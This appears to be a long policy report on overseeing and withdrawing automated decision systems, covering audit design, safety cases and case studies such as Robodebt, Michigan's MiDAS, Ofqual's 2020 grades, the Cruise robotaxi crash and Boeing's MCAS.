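Suppose the benefits agency audits 200 randomly chosen stops a month. It expects ten to be wrong, as 5% of stops are, and wants to know if that rate doubles. It could set a low limit or a high one:

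| Pause the system if the sample contains | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of detecting a doubling in its first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more errors | 4.4% | 42% | 86% |
| 19 or more errors | 0.6% | 7% | 63% |

The higher limit avoids most false alarms but is slower to detect real problems. It would still have an 86% chance of detecting a doubling within two months. The agency could use both limits, investigating at 16 errors and pausing automatic stops at 19.

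Repeated checks cause the opposite problem when a company is trying to pass a test, because a system that should fail can eventually pass by chance. If physicians would disagree with Legion's AI in 3% of cases over the long run, it should fail the 98% test, but it has a 13% chance of passing on any one batch of 250 requests. With a new batch each time, it would have a 50% chance of passing within five attempts. Utah's office says that missing a benchmark stops a company from advancing. Its agreements should also specify how many more attempts the company gets and what it must fix first.

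### Why audits should be random

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated after about three months that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is reassuring about obvious harm, but a patient whose medicine has stopped working may blame her illness and never report a problem.

The benefits agency has the same problem, because most of the people it wrongs may never appeal. If a new fault mainly affected people who can't read the agency's letters, the number of appeals might hardly change. A random audit is as likely to select their cases as anyone else's. Someone outside the project should choose the sample after the decisions are final, so the people running the system can't give those cases special treatment.

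The size of the sample matters more than its percentage. If Nolla issued 200 prescriptions in a month, a 10% audit would cover 20. If 5% of prescriptions contained errors, the audit would have a 36% chance of finding none. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in its second stage, although the signed agreement requires physicians to review all of them. For 1,000 patients, finding no errors would put the upper bound on the error rate at 3% with a 10% check and 0.3% with a full review.

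Audits are poor at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one stop in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 200, whereas a single well-documented complaint could reveal it. The agency should therefore investigate complaints as well.

### Setting out the argument in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The benefits agency's safety case might claim that the system can stop payments, with monthly audits, while causing less harm than its caseworkers did. It would need to support several narrower claims:

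- the silent run covered the same kinds of claim that the system will decide;
- the system caused less harm than the caseworkers on those claims, including for small groups;
- the audits would probably detect a doubling of wrongful stops within two months;
- staff can restore a payment before the claimant misses her rent.

Writing out a safety case makes gaps in the argument easier to see. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care appointments in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart medicine. In a safety case, Doctronic would have to explain why the result applies to the second task, or admit that it might not.

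Each assumption can also have its own stopping rule. If the agency assumes in its case that 10% of claims involve irregular earnings, it could require a new assessment when that share reaches 15%.

The main weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants the system approved. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The agency should pay someone independent to look for flaws in its argument, and publish that person's objections alongside the argument.

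### Preparing to withdraw the system

A stopping rule is of little use if the agency can't manage without the system. Before the first fully automated decision, the agency should have the records, staff, default and money it would need to withdraw the system.

The agency needs records that allow staff to remake every decision. For each case, it should keep the information the system used, the software version, the result and the reasons for it. Doctronic's agreement similarly requires a log of every decision point. Keeping these records reduces privacy, but if the agency deleted the payslips after six months and found a fault after nine, it could not identify the people it had wronged.

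It also needs staff who can still do the work. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 decisions take 25,000 hours a year, or nearly 17 full-time caseworkers. If the agency has kept only four, they could decide 24,000 cases, enough for the 20,000 proposed stops but few of the continuations. The agency should therefore arrange in advance to borrow trained people from other teams. Its own staff should regularly decide some cases without seeing the system's answer, which keeps them in practice and can also serve as an audit.

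The default is what happens to people while the system is off. The agency's safest default is to keep paying. Suppose a fault has doubled the share of wrongful stops to 10%, and the agency needs three months to fix it. If it leaves the system running, about 500 of the 5,000 stops in that period will be wrong, causing 5,000 units of harm. If it suspends all stops and settles the cases at the end, 4,500 people will be paid for an average of six and a half weeks too long, causing about 560 units of harm.

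The right default when an AI system is withdrawn depends on the decision it was making. A patient can usually wait a little longer for an acne cream, but switching off Doctronic's AI could leave someone without heart medicine. A prescription renewal service therefore needs physicians who can take over its unfinished requests the same day.

Finally, the agency needs money for redress. If the fault had gone unnoticed for those three months and each of the 500 people had lost £2,000, the agency would owe them £1 million. Reviewing all 5,000 stops to find those people would take another 1,250 hours. Utah requires companies in its prescription pilots to carry insurance that covers the AI's errors or to self-insure. A public agency could reserve part of its first years' savings from automation to repay people without waiting for them to appeal.

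## Government decisions that were automated and then withdrawn

Governments have fully automated some high-risk decisions and later had to bring people back or abandon the system. The inquiries, audits and court cases that followed show how the errors arose, who noticed them and how long it took to stop them. They can't show how often automation fails, because inquiries usually follow scandals and so leave out both systems that work well and faulty ones that nobody has caught.

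Several of these systems followed simple rules written by people, rather than learning from data, and made the same mistake in every case the rules covered. A better machine-learning model would not have fixed an unlawful rule. Laws that cover only AI may not apply to such systems. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

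Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. Benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the department compared those reports with annual figures from the tax office. Previously, staff looked into mismatches and could ask an employer for payslips before deciding that someone owed money. They did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. Once software took over most of the work, the department started up to 20,000 a week.

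If the recipient did not supply payslips, the software typically used income averaging, which calculated her earnings as if she had received an equal share of her annual income each fortnight.

Suppose a benefit scheme pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above A$200 that fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives the full A$600 each fortnight.

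| Each fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$200 |

Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. On that figure, her benefit should have been A$400 lower in each of the 13 fortnights, so the software calculates a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing. The tax office's total and her own reports are both correct, so checking them for mistakes would not reveal the problem.

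Averaging can also create a false debt for someone who claims all year. If a casual worker earns A$3,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, she is entitled to no benefit in the first and A$600 in the second. Averaging puts her income at A$1,500 in each fortnight, which is enough to remove the benefit entirely, so she appears to owe A$600.

Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but they are not typical benefit claimants. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, warned about the practice in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that". In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he points out that students were especially exposed because the academic year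 and the tax year don't coincide. A student who works full time until February and then starts a course has both full-time wages and a student's income in one tax year.

### Disproving a debt

The department wrote to people and asked them to check their income online. Many confirmed the annual total because it was correct, without realising that the software would then average it. To remove the debt, they had to find payslips or bank statements that could be more than five years old. Some had worked for employers that no longer existed. Others never received the letter because they had moved.

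The department therefore placed the burden of proof on the people least able to meet it. It could have required employers to produce the records, as its staff had done before, but that would have taken time and reduced the savings. When a recipient didn't reply, the software used the average, even though the recipient had not admitted to anything.

People contested their debts and some won, but this didn't stop the scheme. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected the use of averaging in many decisions while the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal against them, although an appeal would have produced a public ruling. The department could therefore lose a case, cancel that person's debt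 and keep using the same method for everyone else.

*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, dates heavy public criticism of the Robodebt scheme to the end of 2016. The scheme ran for almost three more years. In November 2019, with a test case before the Federal Court, the government stopped raising debts based only on averaging and conceded that the debt in that case was unlawful.

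### What the Royal Commission found and what repair cost

In August 2022, the government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Holmes called it a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the overall verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

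The Commission also found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging would need a change in the law. The software worked as its designers intended, so ministers and senior officials can't attribute the failure to a machine that behaved unexpectedly.

The difference a human reviewer would have made is harder to judge. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". But a caseworker told to apply the same average would have produced the same unlawful debt. The earlier reviews were safer mainly because staff looked for evidence of what people had earned each fortnight. Staff also worked slowly, so a bad method could not reach hundreds of thousands of people.

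The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. About 381,000 of them had paid about A$751 million by the time the government agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million in compensation.

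The Commission's evidence about what officials had known led to a second settlement, worth A$475 million. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each, and that payment was due before the end of 2026. The government also planned a law to exempt the money from tax and stop it reducing anyone's benefits. The refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.34 billion. That total excludes the staff time spent on repayments and the inquiry itself, which had a budget of about A$30 million. Money also cannot repair the loss for families who attribute a relative's suicide to a debt notice.

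### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose details didn't match. If the person didn't reply within ten days, or chose an answer that the software treated as an admission, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the case.

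Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. MiDAS also sometimes spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks, which caused the same problem as averaging in Australia. Even a real mismatch doesn't prove fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. An employer may have made a mistake, or a claimant may have misunderstood a question.

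The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment. Someone accused of wrongly claiming $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only then.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the finding was made | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
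|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The 93% error rate often cited for MiDAS comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 of the fully automated findings.

The error rate in the table is about half as high for cases with some human involvement, but that involvement may not have caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to people at random. Staff may have handled more of the cases in which a claimant replied, and those cases would have contained more evidence. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look at one document.

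The review also counted only findings of fraud. To know how many errors the staff caught, the agency would need to know how many suspicions they dismissed. If staff received the same mixture of cases as the software, 85 of every 100 suspicions were false. If they also upheld all 15 genuine ones, they must have upheld about 12 false suspicions for 44% of their findings to be wrong. They would then have dismissed the other 73 false suspicions, a catch rate of 86%. But the figures are also compatible with staff having received stronger cases, and the catch rate could then have been far lower.

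These error rates are much better evidence about the system as a whole. A finding of fraud should be right nearly every time, so both 85% and 44% are far from acceptable. The 44% rate suggests that staff who worked with MiDAS often accepted its fraud flags or applied the same faulty standard of fraud.

The errors were also easy to find. An official who properly investigated ten randomly chosen findings in the first month would almost certainly have discovered the problem. If 85% of findings are wrong, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.15¹⁰, or about six in a billion. If 44% are wrong, it is about 0.3%.

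Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem and brought a federal lawsuit in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August, 22 months after the launch. By 2017 it had returned about $21 million. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state then agreed to a $20 million settlement. State law now requires an employee to examine the facts and independently decide that a violation was intentional before the agency can find fraud.

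### The discretion missing from Australia's job seeker rules

Australia's problems with automated benefit decisions continued after Robodebt. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises job seekers who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or do not complete other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, applies most of the financial penalties.

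Someone who repeatedly misses tasks without a valid reason collects demerits and can enter a "penalty zone". The first failure there costs her one week's payment and the second costs two. After a third, she loses her benefit for four weeks and has to apply again.

Until April 2022, the law left no choice about that last step. If an officer decided that the job seeker had no reasonable excuse, the government "must" reduce or cancel her payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The officer now also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. She may have no good excuse for being late, but cancelling her payment could still be excessive.

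Nobody changed the software. An officer considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse and recorded the result. If there was no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment at once, giving officers no opportunity to consider the new question. Although an officer had looked at every case, nobody had made the decision that the law required.

An auditor could easily mistake this arrangement for human review, because an officer did examine the file. To tell the difference, the auditor would have to ask what the officer was deciding, and whether she could have kept the payment going even after finding that the job seeker had no excuse.

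### Why nobody noticed the change in the law

DEWR had asked for the amendment to support its existing practice and did not expect it to change anything. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked what the removal of "must" would involve and described a discussion as "critically important". After a meeting in April 2021, DEWR repeated that no changes were planned, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia had pursued the matter.

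Both agencies checked the quality of their decisions, but the checks could not have found this fault because they mostly compared decisions with official guidance, which still described the old process. A sample of 1,000 cancellations could have passed every check even though all 1,000 were unlawful. In Michigan, by contrast, ten careful investigations would have been enough to find the problem.

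The software had other faults. Two errors kept 1,165 job seekers in the penalty zone for too long. The repairs caused a third error, which led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people. A fourth error had existed since 2018 and affected 88 people.

In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte completed a review of the system and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. The Weekly Cybers reports that Deloitte used generative AI to produce the report, which contained many errors, and agreed to refund A$97,587 of its A$440,000 fee. The Ombudsman's finding that the cancellations were unlawful doesn't depend on Deloitte's work, since it follows from the wording of the Act and the agencies' own accounts of what their staff did.

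### Ten months to pause the cancellations

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed the problem. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. It made no public announcement that day and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when the legal position was still uncertain, but thought it should have acted without delay after the draft advice. By waiting, DEWR had passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself. If the 985 unlawful decisions were made at an even rate, about 360 of them came after the first warning. A temporary pause would have done very little harm in comparison, because DEWR could have resumed the penalties if its lawyers had found them lawful.

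Despite the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters in February 2025 warning people of a cancellation that could no longer happen. The system also cancelled 45 payments under a separate rule before DEWR paused that rule too, in September 2024. The department paused further penalties in March 2025.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examines what happened to the 964 people affected by the 985 decisions. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with an average of 16% of those using the main employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. Many therefore had circumstances an officer might have taken into account, but the figures don't prove that the missing discretion caused the disparity, because other parts of the framework determined who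 reached the penalty zone.

DEWR reviewed each case and compensated those who, in its view, would have kept their payment if an officer had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, 68% of those whose payments the system had cancelled. That share is the best available evidence of how much the discretion mattered.

It had repaid A$872,964 to 604 people, an average of A$1,445. That is roughly four weeks of the basic payment, so it covers the missed benefit but little else. Anyone who had also paid late fees or borrowed money had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman found this unfair because people had to reconstruct their losses up to three years after a mistake they did not make.

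### The return of cancellations in October 2026

Two of the paused penalties resumed on 26 October 2026. DEWR can again cancel the payments of people who don't re-establish contact with employment services within four weeks of being told to, and suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work. The cancellations that lacked discretion remain paused. The department expects to resume them and the other remaining penalties in early 2027.

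The government's main reason is that Parliament has enacted these penalties and the department has a duty to administer them lawfully. Writing as DEWR's secretary, Duggan (2026) set out the conditions for their return in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. The first two penalties would return only after system testing, changes to the software and better guidance for decision-makers. The rest would wait until the department had ensured "human involvement in key parts of the decision-making process" and the proper use of discretion.

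The order makes some sense. The four-week cancellations went wrong because the software started counting from the wrong notice, so people got about two days too few. Programmers can correct a date and test the result, but they can't test in the same way whether an officer has considered someone's circumstances.

But the rule that has returned affects far more people. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the rule in one year before the pause. By comparison, the unlawful decisions that lacked discretion averaged about 440 a year. If only 1% of the 80,000 people would have made contact in the two days they lost, the dating error would have wrongly cut off 800 people a year.

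Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled. This figure counts legal errors, and many of those people might have lost their payments two days later anyway. The estimate is still a reason to examine the cases, because the department can't tell from the dates alone who would have made contact in time.

Five organisations on the department's own advisory group opposed the return. They argued that DEWR had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on its telephone line for help with unfair penalties. They also noted that automated payment suspensions had continued throughout the pause. The department replied that it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training" (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’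 welfare compliance reboot*).

The critics want the whole framework abolished, so better software would not satisfy them, but some of their objections are narrower. In 2022 Parliament required DEWR's secretary to set rules on fairness, transparency and accessibility in digital employment services. The rules were still a draft more than four years later, when the cancellations resumed. The department had delayed them after the Robodebt report to keep them consistent with wider government reforms. The Ombudsman pointed out that it could have adopted them and revised them later.

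The two sides also disagree about whether a person will decide these cases. The Antipoverty Centre claims in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) that the restored penalties allow cancellation "without human oversight". Duggan mentioned guidance for decision-makers, but promised greater human involvement only for the penalties still on hold. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the Antipoverty Centre responded with a guide to help people understand their rights. DEWR could settle much of the dispute by publishing what officers see before each cancellation and how often they decide against cancelling.

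Compensation for the wider group began only in October 2026. According to *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR is inviting likely victims to apply in batches. A written statement will usually be enough for someone claiming only the missed benefit, and claims for up to A$250 in other losses need little evidence. Larger claims need more, such as rent statements or medical reports. This is an improvement on Robodebt, where people needed old payslips just to disprove a debt, but people with the largest losses must still provide the most evidence.

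### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Teachers in England instead predicted each student's grade and ranked the school's students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the predictions to be too generous, so it used a statistical model to keep results in line with earlier years, a process called standardisation.

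For most classes, the model first calculated what share of the school's students should receive each grade in a subject:

share = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's students who had achieved that grade in recent years. The model also used students' results from earlier exams to predict the share who would achieve the grade, both for the 2020 group (q) and for the previous groups (p). r is the proportion of the 2020 students whose earlier results were available. The model then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

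Suppose 20 students at a school take A-level chemistry, and nobody there has recently achieved the top grade, so C is zero. The predicted share of top grades is 7% for this year's group and 5% for previous ones, and every student has earlier results. The formula gives 2%, or 0.4 of a student, which rounds to zero. Even if one of the students were the best chemist in the school's history, she would probably miss the top grade, however highly her teacher rated her work.

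Standardisation could keep national results stable and still be unfair to an individual student, because it used other people's results to limit hers. Classes with five or fewer students mostly kept the grades their teachers had given, because the school had too little past data to use. Private schools have more small classes, so their students benefited more from this exception.

Teachers had considered every student, but nobody checked whether each student's final grade was right. A school could appeal if the model had used the wrong data or if the school's past results were unrepresentative, but a student could not appeal on the ground that she deserved a higher grade. Ofqual had tested the model on results from 2019. It had no teacher rankings for that year, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks, and the test therefore left out any mistakes that teachers might make in ranking.

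Students received their A-level results on 13 August. About 39% of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. After protests across the country, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August, and each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Scotland had reversed a similar decision six days earlier.

The withdrawal took four days, compared with 22 months in Michigan and more than four years for Robodebt. Hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions and each other's grades. University places depended on the results, so ministers could not delay a decision. By contrast, people usually open a letter about a benefit debt alone, and may assume that the mistake is their own.

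Ofqual also had another set of grades ready, which made withdrawal much easier. Those grades had errors too. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38%, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places. The government lifted its limit on places at medical schools. Many students probably received grades they would not have achieved in an exam, but this did less harm to each of them than wrongly losing a university place would have.

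### Officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, even though its decisions were not fully automated. From 2013 it scored applications with a risk model that learned from past cases. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show why a family had scored highly.

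Officials, not the model, then issued the repayment demands. Under their strict reading of the law, parents could lose a full year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, so some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Investigators also treated all the parents who used a particular childcare agency as suspects. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019, so appeals gave many parents no protection.

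People were involved in the process, but they did not prevent the harm and in some ways caused it. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. It offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, and tens of thousands have since qualified.

An official who receives a name without a reason can check little except whether the paperwork is perfect. Explaining the score might have helped her dismiss some false suspicions, but she would still have had to apply a rule that treated small mistakes and fraud alike. The authority needed to change the rule, how it chose whom to investigate, and what its officials could see.

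### Child benefit and missing return flights

In a more recent British case, the tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families in 2025 after officials had removed a data check. Home Office travel records suggested that the families had left the country and not come back, but the records were incomplete. Some parents had returned by a different route, and others had booked a flight but never taken it.

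In a trial, HMRC had also checked payroll records, which could show that a parent was still working in the UK. It dropped that check to speed up the process. Parents whose payments had stopped then had to prove that they still lived in the UK, sometimes with documents from schools, doctors and banks. After press reports that autumn, HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and said it would give parents a month to reply before stopping payments.

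The matching rule was very simple, and more human reviewers would not have helped if they had seen only the same travel records. The payroll check gave HMRC independent evidence at little expense. The extra month is also cheap, since child benefit for one child was then about £113 a month. Even if all 23,500 families had one child and had left the country, waiting would have cost about £2.7 million.

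## Vehicles and aircraft in which human control was restored

An agency that wrongly stops a payment can restore it later, as HMRC did, but no appeal can undo a death caused by a faulty car or aircraft. Such a fault can kill someone within seconds, so a person with the authority to override the system may have too little time to do so.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman stepped onto a crossing against the signal and stopped in front of a Nissan. Its human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

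Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the collision from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 seconds before | The woman stepped onto the crossing, and the Cruise car kept accelerating |
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hit her |
| 0.78 seconds before | She entered the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
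| 0.25 seconds before | The car's software ordered it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | The car stopped |
| 1.83 seconds after | It moved off again |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connected, but the car was already pulling over |
| 8.8 seconds after | The car stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software had misread the collision as a side impact and did not detect the woman under the car. It therefore tried to pull over into a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. Leaving the lane is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another collision. The car stopped early only because her legs made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

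When it released the investigation's findings, Cruise said its car "unavoidably struck her". But the technical report found that the car would have missed her completely if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. Few people could have reacted within 0.78 seconds, so a human driver would probably have hit her too. The second movement is much harder to excuse, because the report accepted that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and stayed put until finding out what had happened.

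Koopman objects that the technical report keeps changing its standard of comparison. The report treats the car as a highly capable robot when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian, predicting that she will be gone in time, but as an ordinary human driver when it is slow to brake. A deployer could avoid this by choosing, before any crash, the standard of human driving it will use for comparison.

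One of the remote staff later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. But the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second, so nobody could have stopped it from moving off. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation, or by keeping a safety driver on board.

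Waiting would have held up some traffic. Suppose Cruise's cars had a collision every 50,000 miles and waited five minutes after each one. Over the five million miles they had driven, they would have had 100 collisions and blocked a lane for a little over eight hours in total. Collisions usually involve one car at a time, unlike the requests that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout, so a small team could review each collision before letting the car move.

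### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's handling of the crash was a separate failure. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Staff planned to play a 45-second recording and let the "video speak for itself". Internet problems probably stopped officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. City transport, police and fire officials saw the full video and discussed it with the company.

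Cruise also had to file a written report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describing events before, during and after the crash. Its report left out the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but it did not correct the report or mention the dragging in a second one ten days after the crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the company's cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In early November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

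Regulators can override a whole fleet by suspending its permit, but they need accurate information to use this power well. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for three weeks after the crash, and its chief executive called the collision an "extremely rare event". If the company had described the dragging clearly on 3 October, regulators could have considered suspending the service, or at least the pull-over manoeuvre, much sooner.

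Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and report annually on its compliance, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The later admission is a reason to be cautious about even thorough internal inquiries.

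Fortune (2024) reported that by January 2024 Cruise had lost much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its workforce, and GM had scaled back its plans for self-driving cars. Cruise returned to public roads that year with people behind the wheel. In December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. The crash and its aftermath had set Cruise back badly, but they may not have been the only reason it closed.

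### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved conventional flight-control software, not AI. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, in which the wings lose lift, these engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than US rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

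MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure it, but a single faulty one could set off the software. Documents from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and the NTSB, the accident investigator, show how the failure developed:

1. The left sensor gave a reading that was far too high. It differed from the right sensor by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one.
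2. Once the pilots had retracted the wing flaps and were flying without the autopilot, MCAS pushed the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, which takes about nine seconds.
3. A pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which moved the stabiliser back and brought the nose up.
4. Releasing the switches reset MCAS. The faulty sensor still gave a high reading, so about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

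Each new MCAS command moved the stabiliser from its current position. If MCAS moved it by 2.5 degrees and the pilot reversed only 2 degrees each time, five cycles would leave it 2.5 degrees out of position. Eventually, pulling back on the column would not be enough to hold the nose up. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully reverse the last few movements, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*.

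### Why a formal override did not save the crews

The pilots had two ways to override MCAS. They could use the trim switches to oppose each movement of the stabiliser, or flip a pair of cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. After using the cutout switches, they had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

A different Lion Air crew had saved the same aircraft on its previous flight. After several unexpected movements, the captain flipped the cutout switches to turn off the motor. He then turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. This in effect quickly tested what was causing the trouble, and the crew had enough time and height to do it. They flew on to their destination using the wheel.

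The override worked on that flight, but the next crew did not learn what had happened. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that the captain told an engineer about several alerts, but the runaway stabiliser was not recorded in the flight or maintenance logs. The sensor was still off by 21 degrees when the aircraft took off again.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded from the earlier flight, whose crew had survived the same fault, that an average crew with no warning of the problem could identify it and respond correctly. One success is very weak evidence for this, especially since the second crew had already failed. Even if only one crew in ten could have coped, the first crew to face the fault would have had a one in ten chance of surviving it.

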